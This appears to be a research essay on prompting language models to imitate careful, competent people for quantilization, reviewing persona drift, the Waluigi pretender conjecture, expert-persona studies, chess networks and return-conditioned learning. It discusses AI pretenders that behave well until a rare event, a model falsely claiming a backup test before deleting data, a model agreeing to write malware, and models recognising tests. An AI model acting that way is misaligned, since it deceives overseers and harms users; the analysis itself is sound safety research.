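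A test of caution also needs a control for the effect of having any persona. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) includes unrelated personas, such as a person who is always on time. If a punctual persona changed a model's choices as much as a cautious one, the cautious persona's effect would have little to do with caution.

Some personas affect what a model is willing to do. In *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), seven assistants played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt and the computer HAL 9000. At the start of a conversation, the assistants were more likely to answer harmful requests in character than without a persona, and also more likely to refuse harmless ones. A persona can therefore make an assistant less cautious, but the experiment doesn't show whether one can make it more cautious, because none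 of the eight characters was a careful professional.

A prompt that looks successful on a few dozen ordinary tasks could still fail on an unusual one, because a short test can easily miss the situations where caution matters most. *The Shadow Self* (2026) found that all 21 agents it tested took risky actions, and even the best had a rate of 10.7%. The worst tenth of the scenarios accounted for about 37% of the risky actions, and the worst fifth for 63%.

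Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *MicroVerse*, recorded what agents wrote about themselves separately from what they did. They put 25 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 in a simulated world where water was scarce. Each agent had a fixed profile and an editable one, both listing its values and moral limits, but nothing enforced those limits. Over nine runs, the agents added 111 moral limits, 27 of them about self-deception, such as a promise not to "rationalize inaction as strategy". One agent, Hale, rewrote its profile five times in one run and eventually described itself as capable of self-deception, but never completed a trade. The instructions asked agents to compare their old and new profiles, which invites this kind of writing. Ng and colleagues also caution that an edited profile doesn't show that an agent's actions have changed.

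### Showing careful work

A prompt can show what careful people have written instead of describing a careful person. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic gave base models a prompt of 14 invented conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The prompt improved the models' results on tests of those qualities, and larger models benefited more. In 2023, Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues found that three fixed examples and a short instruction could bring base models close to trained assistants. Hao Zhao and colleagues reported in 2024 that this method still did worse than fine-tuning on established benchmarks, especially with stronger base models. These benchmarks mostly score the quality and manner of answers, so the results are better evidence of how the author the model imitates writes than of how that author acts.

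In 2021, Mark Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained further on public code, with prompts that contained subtly buggy code. Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even when the prompt also told it to write correct code. The gap grew with model size. One would expect this from a model that predicts text, since a buggy file probably has an author who tends to write bugs, and an instruction to write correct code is weak evidence against that.

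The mixture formula shows why a demonstration can be stronger evidence than a claim. In the example where 70% of plan-writers are careful, suppose one in five careful plans records how each step was checked, but only one in 50 careless plans does. Including such a record in the prompt raises the careful share from 70% to about 96%. A careless person can claim to be careful with no effort, but producing a convincing record of checks takes much of the effort of checking. The record still doesn't help rule out a source that can fake it.

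A description can also backfire. Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* points out that people tend to write down rules where somebody is likely to break them, so a forum rule against discussing pink elephants is evidence that people on the forum discuss them. Similarly, a prompt that describes an engineer as never skipping a safety check could be the opening of an accident report. Nardo also argues that once a prompt has specified a character in detail, specifying the opposite character takes very little extra information. Both points are theoretical, but it is easy to test whether "never skips a check" works worse than a page of completed checks.

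Demonstrations also have limits. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (Wilkens, 2026) describes a finding that prompting a current model with prose from an earlier period did not make it write consistently in that period's style. Fine-tuning produced text that fooled simple automated judges but not human experts. Similarly, prompting a model with a page of careful engineering may not keep it to what a careful engineer would do.

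The model also has to connect the description with the right speaker. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studied what happens when an agent loses its system prompt, the instructions that software places ahead of a conversation. An agent had been playing a character called Paul, and the earlier conversation still showed this. But after an ordinary greeting, it treated Paul as someone else and denied that it could communicate with the user through the chat service Discord.

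### Simulated people who do too well

A faithful imitation of people includes their mistakes, but language models often leave these out. In 2023, Gati Aher and colleagues had models simulate people answering general-knowledge questions from earlier human experiments. Some of the newer models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, gave far more accurate answers than a real group of people did.

Work on simulated students has found the same problem. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites a large study in which models did well on test questions even when told to act as struggling students. Teachers who tutored simulated students complained that the students' language was too complex for the learners they were supposed to be. Another group compared simulated students with real tutoring conversations and found that prompting worked poorly. Further training worked better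 but had clear limits.

Making a simulated person unrealistically accurate could also make them less careful, since careful people take many of their precautions because they expect to make mistakes. An engineer who might misread a gauge, for example, asks a colleague to read it as well. A model that simulates an engineer who is always right may be less likely to include the second reading, even though the model itself may be wrong about the gauge.

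Wilkens reports that language models reproduce the overall pattern of a group's answers more reliably than the answers of individuals. This suits quantilization, which needs the distribution of actions that careful people would take rather than one person's choice. But Wilkens also describes a simulation of 101 authors that reduced the differences within groups. A base distribution with the same fault could leave out the one engineer in 50 who would notice a danger the others miss.

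A model can also behave differently when it recognizes an experiment. In a study that Wilkens cites, GPT-4o and Qwen3 identified the experiment in 53% of the cases examined. When the researchers enforced stricter standards, including one that kept agents from guessing the hypothesis, many previously reported social effects disappeared. A model that recognizes a test of caution may predict how people behave when tested. Most training text was written by people who weren't facing serious consequences at the time, so it contains much more talk about danger than examples of people acting in dangerous situations.

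### Distributions that prompts struggle to reach

Even someone who knew exactly what careful people would do might not find a prompt that gives each action the right probability. In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) studied this problem for a single next token. They chose a target probability for every token in a model's vocabulary, then searched for a short prompt that brought the model's output probabilities as close as possible to those targets. Some prompts consisted of real tokens. Others, called soft prompts, were lists of numbers fed directly into the model, which allow a wider search but don't correspond to any text. The models ranged from GPT-2 to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

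How hard a target was to match depended on its entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. Prompts could approximate targets with very low entropy, where one token is almost certain, or very high entropy, where all tokens are about equally likely. Targets with moderate entropy were the hardest, and even soft prompts often failed to match them. Untrained networks showed the same pattern, so pretraining is not the cause.

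A careful human policy often has moderate entropy, because several actions are sensible and some are more common than others. But the hardest targets in the experiment assigned probabilities to arbitrary tokens. Targets were easier when a few tokens stood out, or when a language model had produced the distribution, even if it was a different model. Human choices probably look more like these easier targets. The result is therefore only a mild warning about careful human actions, which in any case usually take many tokens to describe.

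Wang and colleagues also measured KL divergence in the same direction as ordinary training, so even a very good score doesn't rule out actions the careful human never takes.

### Pretenders and a single bad act

Even if a prompt produces a careful author, that author may not last. The model's output becomes part of the document, and the model updates its prediction of the author based on it.

Nardo argues that this process favors bad characters. A prompt may fit both a good character and a bad one pretending to be good. A good character wouldn't do something openly bad, so if the character does, the good one becomes very improbable. Good behavior doesn't rule out the pretender, who also behaves well most of the time. Nardo calls the two characters "luigi" and "waluigi", after a Nintendo hero and his rival, and conjectures that a long enough conversation will usually end with the model playing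 the pretender.

Commenters objected that good behavior is also evidence against a pretender. For example, suppose a careful engineer records every check, a pretender records only half of them, and the model starts with equal probability on each. Every recorded check doubles the odds in favor of the careful engineer, so after ten the odds are 1,024 to 1. A skipped check would show that the engineer is a pretender, but it becomes less likely with each recorded check. The chance of ever seeing one approaches 50% and never exceeds it.

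Sampling one step at a time from a perfect Bayesian mixture of authors produces the same texts, with the same probabilities, as picking one author at the start and sampling the whole text from that author. A long conversation therefore gives authors who only pretend to be careful more chances to reveal themselves, but it doesn't create more of them. If these pretenders make up 1% of the mixture after the prompt, at most 1% of conversations can reveal one.

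How much good behavior lowers the odds of a pretender depends on how often the pretender would have misbehaved. If it skips one check in 1,000, then 1,000 recorded checks reduce its odds to about 37% of what they were. If it behaves perfectly until some rare event, its good behavior before the event doesn't reduce its odds at all. Nardo accepted that the objection was probably right about the mathematics, but replied that training may have removed the clumsy pretenders and left those that behave perfectly until a rare event.

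Another commenter defended the original claim by pointing out that a model can only take in a limited amount of text. Suppose the model in the example remembers only the last ten checks. The pretender's probability can never fall below one in 1,025, so each new check has about a one in 2,050 chance of being skipped. After 5,000 checks, the chance of at least one skipped check is about 96%, compared with about 50% for a model with perfect memory. If the pretender stops recording checks once it has been exposed, the model never returns to the careful engineer.

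Current models can take in far more than ten actions. Of the seven models that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested, six have context windows of between 131,000 and 262,000 tokens, and the seventh has one of a million. A model may still use the evidence from those actions badly, though. The same commenter suggested that many small pieces of evidence are harder to track than a single large one, and Falck and colleagues' finding that uncertainty doesn't shrink as it should with more data makes this plausible. A model with this weakness would give too little weight to 1,000 good actions and still react fully to one bad one.

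The original evidence for the conjecture was thin. Nardo pointed to conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned rude and never became polite again. One commenter had never seen such a change and suspected that people had selected striking cases. Others noted that villains in fiction also turn good or prove to be heroes in disguise. Nardo later conceded that the change to a pretender isn't inevitable, since a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

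### A model's own actions as evidence

A model can also go wrong by treating its own choices as evidence about the world, a problem Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2021. This happens when the people in the training data knew something the model doesn't.

Suppose a tank is under pressure half the time. Engineers read a gauge, release the pressure if there is any, and otherwise open the valve immediately. A model trained on records of their actions but not the gauge readings predicts that an engineer will open the valve immediately half the time, so when it acts, it does so half the time. If it then treats that action as an engineer's, it predicts that the tank was safe, because an engineer would only have opened the valve immediately if there was no pressure. But the model opened the valve without a gauge reading, so the tank was under pressure in half of those cases.

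Ortega and colleagues call such conclusions delusions. They propose that the model treat its own actions as interventions, meaning choices it made itself, which carry no information about what an expert would have known. Only what happens afterwards should change its beliefs. Ordinary pretraining doesn't make this distinction, because the model wrote none of the text it learns from.

Treating its own actions as evidence about the author is especially risky for a model prompted to act as a careful person, because careful people usually have reasons for what they do. The better the prompt establishes that the author is careful, the more the model will infer from an action that the author must have checked first. A model might write that it has tested a backup when it has run no test, then delete the original as a careful person would after a successful test. A quantilizer that chooses among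 written plans could avoid part of this problem by rejecting any plan that relies on an observation nobody has made.

### How long characters last

Most measurements of drift come from post-trained assistants, which have a default character to return to. Leins and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about a day at school. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. After every four turns, four models that could not see the persona rated 18 symptoms, for a total score of 0 to 54.

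| Given to the model during the conversation | Average score at the start | Average score at the end | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| A two-sentence reminder, three times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| The full persona, three times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Corrections for the behavior that had changed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

A separate model wrote the corrections by comparing the character's recent behavior with its behavior at the start. Repeating the full persona worked only briefly. The average score rose by 0.8 points across the intervals that contained a repetition and fell by 5.2 points across the others, though the second figure includes the steep initial drop. Earlier work found that models could still describe their persona correctly when asked, after their behavior had drifted.

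The experiment measures whether the character stays the same, not whether it resembles a real student, who might also show fewer symptoms as the conversation goes on. Leins and colleagues left out mild and default personas because those barely drift. This is somewhat reassuring for prompts that describe a careful professional, whose manner is much closer to an assistant's default.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied drift in 57 real working sessions, mostly programming, between people and AI agents. They copied a session at several points and asked the assistant in each copy unrelated questions, such as which programming language it liked best. Without the session, assistants usually say they have no preferences, but after part of a session, many named a language. To separate this from the effect of length alone, they compared each session with filler text of the same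 length. On a representative session, 17 of 23 models showed a difference of at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. In a later test, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

The drift appeared early and didn't grow over the session. Shuffled sessions and sessions on unrelated work had similar effects. This fits better with the idea that the model infers from the text what kind of exchange it is in than with the idea that it gradually forgets its instructions. Agent software often replaces older parts of a session with a summary to save space, and this made almost no difference on average across 169 cases. But the size of the drift depended on which model did the judging, and across all 57 sessions the average scores from different judges differed even in the direction of the drift. Ding and colleagues also measured only how the agent spoke, and an agent that says it likes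 Python may be just as careful with a database as one that says it has no preferences.

*The Assistant Axis* measured how far three models drifted from the assistant character, using their internal activity rather than their answers. The models drifted only slightly during coding and writing conversations of up to 15 turns, but all three drifted much further in conversations about a user's emotional problems or the nature of AI. Most work that needs a careful engineer is more like coding than therapy, so its subject matter probably helps limit drift.

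In the fictional-character experiment, Luz de Araujo and colleagues continued the conversations for more than 100 rounds. The models gradually fell out of character when the conversation was about the character, and did so faster when users gave them ordinary tasks. Larger models stayed in character better, but none did so fully. As the models fell out of character, they refused more harmful requests. For example, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, at first answered a question about how to kill someone painfully, but refused it after 102 rounds.

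The villains became more like ordinary assistants, which is the opposite of what one would expect from Nardo's conjecture. This doesn't show that drift is safe, because a persona more careful than the assistant would presumably also fade toward the assistant and lose some of its care. A base model has no trained default to return to, so the author it simulates could drift toward whatever the latest text suggests.

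Fine-tuning may make characters last longer. In simulations of public meetings, *Point of Order* (2025) measured how recognizable each speaker remained. Recognizability changed over a simulation by an average of 0.128 for models that relied on prompts and 0.080 for models fine-tuned on the speakers. However, fine-tuning reduced the change in only 12 of 18 comparisons.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which copies of Llama 2 70B talked to each other and drifted significantly within eight rounds. A quantilizer that draws each complete plan from a fresh copy of the prompt would avoid much of this drift. But an agent that has to respond to events can't plan everything in advance, and each action it takes adds to the text from which the model infers who is writing.

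## Does asking for an expert produce expertise?

A quantilizer's base distribution has to come from people who are competent as well as careful, because a cautious engineer who misunderstands a machine can still wreck it. People usually ask a model for competence by telling it that it is an expert, as in "You are a world-class expert in physics". As the claim gets stronger, the model's performance could rise, level off or fall.

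On Hubinger and colleagues' account, the quality of a model's work should rise with evidence of a better author until the model reaches the limit of its ability, then level off. Nardo's argument about the character with an IQ of 9000 implies that quality should peak and then fall, since fictional geniuses make stupid mistakes. Quality might also stay the same throughout, because an assistant that developers have trained to give its best answer may do so whatever role the prompt assigns.

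A rising curve would not show who the author is, since a switch from a strong person to a strong AI would also raise it. A falling curve would be a clearer warning, though poor authors are only one possible cause.

### Expert personas on exam questions

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2024) tested 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions with four families of models. Adding a role did not improve accuracy. Picking the best role for each question in hindsight did, but methods for predicting that role often did no better than choosing at random. The gain from hindsight is less impressive than it sounds, because a model with a 10% chance of answering a question correctly in any role would almost certainly succeed at least once in 162 independent attempts.

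*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on harder questions. Six OpenAI and Google models answered 198 doctoral-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, 25 times each under every prompt. On GPQA, no expert persona reliably beat the baseline for any model, even when the expert's field matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, expert personas did not significantly improve the accuracy of five of the six models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved with all five expert personas, by 8.9 percentage points with the engineer persona. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no such gain.

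Personas that claimed ignorance had more effect than expert ones. On GPQA, o4-mini did worse when told to act as a layperson, a young child, or a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. But the young-child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 9.8 points, which Basil and colleagues regard as a quirk of that model. When its assigned expertise was in the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of about 11 of the 25 attempts per question.

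The study used GPQA's default system prompt, which calls the model "a very intelligent assistant". The baseline therefore already contained a mild claim of ability, which makes a gain from asking for an expert harder to find.

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested expert personas with nine open-weight assistants on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and found small gains. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the persona helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points with each step from broad to focused to niche expertise, by 0.7 points with each level of education, and by 0.2 points with each step closer to the task's own field.

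Even the 0.8 points may not come from expertise. Another model wrote these expert descriptions after reading the question, so a niche expert might be "an expert in Minoan civilization". Naming the question's topic could itself help the assistant.

The same study gave the assistants irrelevant details, such as the name Gustavo or a favorite color, and performance fell by almost 30 points in the worst case. Luz de Araujo and colleagues scored each model by the worst of 12 names or six colors, which exaggerates the typical harm. Larger models were no more robust to a favorite color than smaller ones. Even so, when irrelevant details can move the score this much, a gain of one or two points is weak evidence that the model is predicting a better author.

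Describing the person who asks can also affect accuracy. In *Who's Asking?* (2025), models lost up to 55% of their baseline accuracy on a set of biomedical research questions when the prompt described an asker with no connection to the subject. Describing an asker from the field improved accuracy for almost all the models. This resembles the ibuprofen example, where the wording of the question alone changed the likely author.

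*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports the least favorable results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral 7B correctly worked out the probability that two dice total at least 3, but with a math expert's persona it miscounted the outcomes and got the answer wrong.

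The personas did better on tasks where the style of the answer mattered. On a test that another model graded out of 10, long personas raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information and by 0.60 for science and engineering, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts an assistant into an instruction-following mode that improves format and tone but interferes with recall.

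The harm from longer personas seems to come more from the extra text than from the character it describes. In Hu and colleagues' other results, models trained on worked reasoning from a stronger model scored higher on reasoning, coding and science with every persona, whatever its field, and experts did little better than random characters. The harm could also be Nardo's effect, with each extra line of praise making fiction more likely, but these results favor the simpler explanation.

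### What a flat result leaves open

These studies mostly tested post-trained assistants and mostly scored whether the answer was right. Asking for an expert could leave scores on such a test unchanged for several reasons, some of which would matter a great deal for a quantilizer.

The simplest explanation is that the assistant already answers as well as it can, so telling it that it is an expert doesn't improve its answers, but telling it that it is ignorant can still make them worse. This fits the asymmetry that Basil and colleagues found. It is also consistent with the professor prompt helping the older models that Andreas discusses.

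Perhaps the sentence is weak evidence, like the claim "I am careful", because non-experts can write it just as easily. It seems less likely that the persona had no effect on the models, because that would not explain why they declined questions outside their supposed field.

The more worrying possibility is that better and worse authors cancel out. Suppose that an assistant gets 70% of questions right, that a real expert would get 80%, and that a fictional expert would get 50%. If the claim moves 20% of the predictions to the real expert and 10% to the fictional one, the score is

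0.7 × 70% + 0.2 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 70%

The test shows no change, even though one draw in ten now comes from a novelist. Basil and colleagues found that personas can dramatically change results on individual questions, in both directions, while the average barely moves. This pattern would appear if opposing effects cancelled out, although any change of wording might also produce it.

The measurements are also fairly coarse. The two confidence intervals that Basil and colleagues report for gains are 11 to 14 points wide, so a real improvement of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

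A better test would use a base model and strengthen the claim of expertise in small steps, from "a doctor" to "the greatest doctor who ever lived", while keeping the prompt the same length. It would also record the kinds of mistakes the model makes. Invented drugs and dramatic recoveries would suggest that the model is writing fiction, while ordinary confusions would suggest that it is imitating a real but weak doctor. Basil and colleagues went no further than "world-class", which real people say about themselves, so their results barely test Nardo's prediction.

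In a course project that took about four days, a participant made the implausible claim to Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it was superintelligent, then had it play 30 text adventure games that reward unethical choices. The model behaved slightly worse than with an ordinary prompt, but it played each game only once with each prompt, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The participant then gave both versions 400 harmful requests, in a setting that told the model its developer was training it to comply with everything. The "superintelligent" version refused more often. In one case, the ordinary version agreed to write malware because it reasoned that it couldn't write any that worked. A model that believed it was superintelligent couldn't use that excuse, which may explain some of the extra refusals. If so, the assistant treated the claim as a fact about itself rather than as the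 start of a story about a dangerous machine. The participant warned against taking the results too seriously. Neither test measured whether the claim made Claude more capable.

### When skill is a number

Chess avoids some of these problems. Players have ratings based on their results, from about 500 for beginners to 3000 for the best professionals. The records of online games include both players' ratings, and chess programs can evaluate every move. Researchers can therefore train a network to predict the moves of a player with a given rating, then prompt it for the moves of a stronger player.

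A network does not automatically learn to use the rating in its prompt. *ChessGPT* (2023) describes a language model trained on games and writing about chess whose moves barely improved when the prompt stated a higher rating. The paper suggests that the model had learned to play roughly like an average player. Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, had more success by attaching a text encoder to a strong chess network and training it on prompts built from the players' actual ratings and other details of real games. Its play changed smoothly with the rating in the prompt.

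Where such a network does follow the rating, it can still run out of ability. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a network called Allie on 91 million games and tested several versions in online games against people. They estimated each version's strength from its results:

| How Allie chose its moves | Strength against 1100-rated players | Strength against 2500-rated players |
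|---|---|---|
| Sampled, asked for the opponent's rating | 1134 | 2136 |
| Always the likeliest move, asked for 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Asked for the opponent's rating, with a fixed amount of search | 1180 | 2318 |
| The same, with more search where people would think longer | 1196 | 2528 |

With sampling alone, Allie was a fair match for opponents rated up to about 2100, but weaker than those rated above that. The training set had roughly equal numbers of games from each rating band, so a request for a high rating was not outside the data. The network apparently couldn't do in a single step what a grandmaster does by thinking ahead. Asking for a higher rating didn't close the gap, but letting the network look ahead did. Without that, its strength levelled off as the requested rating rose, as Hubinger and colleagues' account predicts, and did not then fall.

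Asking a chess model to play like a weaker player, by contrast, leaves most of its knowledge in place. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, another network that predicts human moves at a given rating, in *Playing Dumb*. They collected over a million positions where it blunders when asked to play like a weak player but finds the best move when asked to play like a strong one. Simple classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts, such as whether a piece is under threat, from the network's internal activity with about 96% accuracy, and this accuracy hardly changed with the requested rating.

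Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal activity into a choice of move. They trained a separate version for each concept and tested it on positions it had not seen:

| Requested rating | Best move found, original network | Best move found, new final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 87.0% |
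| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 91.2% |

In its "weak player" state, the network still represented the board well enough for strong play. The original network may make some of its mistakes before the final layer, since the requested rating enters earlier. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, found that a higher rating shifts the computation behind a chess move deeper into a newer network, Maia-3. For moves that attack the king and queen at once, the average depth increased by 0.5 to 0.9 of a layer, out of eight.

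The chess results make the ceiling explanation for the persona studies more believable. A prompt can make a network use less of what it learned in training, and it can remove that restriction, but it can't add knowledge. An assistant that nobody has asked to perform below its ability has little restriction to remove. So for a quantilizer, prompting for an ordinary competent engineer may lower performance somewhat from the model's best, and the scoring can recover part of that loss.

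### Asking for a good result

A rating summarizes many games, so it measures skill much better than a single good result does. As Paster and colleagues' gambling example showed, asking for a good result can select for luck. The systems they studied learn from past records and take a requested total score, or "return", as input. *Decision Transformer* (2021), which introduced a well-known version, reported a strong correlation between requested and achieved returns. But most tests of these systems used games and simulated robots with almost no randomness.

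Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a system learns from unlimited data. If β(a | s) is how often people in the records took action a in situation s, and g is the requested return, the system takes the action with probability

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

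This again follows from Bayes' rule, which favors actions that often came before the requested return, whether or not they are good on average. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always earns 0.99, while a gamble has a 1% chance of earning 1 and otherwise earns nothing. The safe action never earns exactly 1, so a system asked for a return of 1 gambles every time and earns 0.01 on average. Asking for 0.99 would have worked almost perfectly.

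Another of their examples looks more like a search for experts. Suppose that 1% of past decisions used a method that succeeds 99% of the time, and the rest used a method that succeeds 1% of the time. Half of all successes then came from the good method. If someone asks a system that imitates these decisions for a success, it will use the good method half the time, up from 1%. The other half of the time, it will copy people who used the bad method and got lucky.

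Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a limit on how much can go wrong:

requested return − average return achieved ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here H is the number of steps, each worth at most one point, α is the smallest share of records that reach the requested return from any starting point, and ε is the largest chance that a step turns out differently from usual. With 10 steps and ε = 0.001, asking for a return that half the records reach loses at most 0.4 points out of 10. Asking for one that only 1% of the records reach raises the limit to 10.2 points, which exceeds the whole scale and so guarantees nothing. The term 1/α plays the same role as 1/q does for a quantilizer. It grows as the requested return becomes rarer, because luck can then explain a larger share of the records that reach it.

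Paster and colleagues prove that a request works reliably only if learning that it was fulfilled would not change one's forecast of how the world responds to each action. "The patient recovered" fails this test because learning of the recovery makes it more likely that the patient had a lucky response to treatment. "The doctor checked the patient's kidneys before prescribing" comes much closer to passing.

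Long tasks are a problem even when luck plays no part in the outcome. The system conditions on the result of a whole attempt, so the records must include an attempt in which someone did nearly everything right. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which the number of records needed grows as ten to the power of half the number of steps, which is 10 billion records for 20 steps. They also show that these systems cannot, in general, combine the good first half of one attempt with the good second half of another.

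### Requests beyond the data

A user can also ask for a return higher than any in the training data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the training objective doesn't determine what happens then. Results vary. On the Atari game Seaquest, *Decision Transformer* beat the best example in its training data when asked for a higher return. *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2024) cites several earlier papers in which impossible requests did no harm and sometimes helped. But Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that performance can drop sharply, which they attributed to both weak training data and model design. Their remedy gives more weight to the best examples and penalizes the model for straying from the data when the requested return is too high.

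Users can also ask a chess network to play like an expert. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) built Maia-3, which represents a rating as a point on a line between a weak player at 0 and an engine-level player at 5000. A user could ask for a rating of 4500, but Maia-3 was trained on human games, which contain no examples of how a player that strong moves.

These systems are trained only on real attempts at the task, so when performance drops after an impossible request, imitation of fiction cannot be the reason. The network is extrapolating beyond its training data. A language model could fail in the same way, so a drop in accuracy after an absurd claim of genius would not be enough to confirm Nardo's account; the mistakes would also have to look like fiction.

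### Doing better than everyone in the data

A model can also outperform everyone it learned from without predicting what an exceptional person would do. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three small networks on chess games, each using only games by players below a certain rating, with no information about anyone's skill. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500.

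They did this only at a low temperature. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely output. At a temperature of 1, the model samples in proportion to its predicted probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely move.

The proof that temperature matters is short. A perfect imitator of k players, each equally likely to supply a move, predicts the average of their choices:

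P(move | position) = (1/k) × Σ Pᵢ(move | position)

If the model samples from this average, its expected score is the average of the players' expected scores, which can't exceed the best player's. But if every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six blunders, each with a probability of 10%, then always choosing the most likely move finds the best move every time, while sampling finds it only 40% of the time, because no single blunder is as likely as the best move.

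The improvement came mostly from a few critical positions. A low temperature raised the chance of winning by only about 2 points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found less variety in these stronger players' moves and suspect that this is the reason, since a vote can't remove a mistake that most of the voters make.

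In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show how much voting can improve accuracy when mistakes are independent. They simulated 100 experts who each knew the right answer to only 20% of the questions about an invented world and made random errors on the rest. A small language model trained on the experts' writing got over 80% right when it always chose the most likely answer. When it sampled at temperature 1, it did about as well as a single expert.

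The same paper describes a second way a model can outperform every individual it learned from, one that doesn't depend on voting. If people write mostly about what they know, the model learns law mostly from lawyers and medicine mostly from doctors, and ends up with broader knowledge than any of them. This works only if the people who are more likely to write about a question are also more likely to answer it correctly. A prompt can take advantage of this by resembling what people in the field write, without mentioning how brilliant they are.

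Neither method predicts what a genius would do. A grandmaster sometimes plays a move that hardly any ordinary player would consider, and a vote among ordinary players would discard it along with the blunders. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. This is mostly an advantage when the model is meant to act as a careful human, because the prompt describes nothing extraordinary and so gives the model no reason to switch to predicting strange authors.

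Voting, however, undermines the quantilizer's guarantee. In the example with six blunders, always choosing the likeliest move makes that move 2.5 times as likely as it is under sampling, which is no worse than a quantilizer with q = 0.4. But over 40 such moves, the system plays one particular sequence every time, while sampling would produce it only about once in 8 quadrillion games. With an increase that large, the guarantee no longer gives a useful bound. Each move may still be ordinary, but the argument for safety now depends on people making different mistakes rather than the same ones.

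Competent people often share careless habits. If 60% of competent engineers skip a second reading of the gauge when they are in a hurry, a model that samples its actions will skip it 60% of the time, and one that always chooses the most likely action will skip it every time. Voting removes unusual precautions as readily as unusual mistakes, so it would be safer to vote only on questions of fact, such as how much pressure a valve can take, and to keep sampling when choosing what to do.

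## Can training labels and fine-tuning do what a prompt cannot?

Anyone can type "I am careful", so the sentence is weak evidence about its author. Developers who control the training have stronger tools. They can add labels that the training text's authors didn't write, leave out text written after a certain date, or fine-tune the pretrained model until it behaves like a chosen character.

### Labels that authors don't write

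Hubinger and colleagues propose training on text labeled with its date and web address. Developers would insert these labels at random points in each document, between special markers. A user could then begin a prompt with the date and address of an engineering journal, and the model would continue it as a typical article from that journal. A parody of the journal would normally appear at a different address, so the label helps to exclude it.

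Random placement also lets users ask the model to predict a label from the text. They can stop the model partway through a plan, insert the opening marker, and see which addresses it predicts. If it gives a 30% chance to a site for short stories, the prompt hasn't excluded novelists. The prediction is only the model's guess, but using it to check the plans a quantilizer draws would take little compute.

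Nardo's objection to a sentence that certifies a prompt was that it is just more text by an unknown author. A label avoids this objection if somebody other than the author assigns it and rarely makes mistakes. Suppose 10% of documents are careful work, and the labeler correctly marks 90% of those as "careful". The value of the label then depends on how often the labeler marks other documents by mistake:

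| Other documents wrongly marked "careful" | Careful share of all documents marked "careful" |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% |

A model that predicts well will reproduce these shares when a prompt starts with the label. Even in the last row, one author in 1,000 is wrong, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could pick a wrong author's output up to 10% of the time.

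Hubinger and colleagues therefore want developers to commit to accurate labels throughout training and make that commitment as obvious to the model as possible. They think a false label in a prompt is usually harmless if the training data contained none, because the model should have learned how its training text was collected, and prompts aren't part of that text. But a model that has learned to predict any text resembling its training data, whatever its source, could treat the labels in prompts as unreliable too.

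### Experiments with labels

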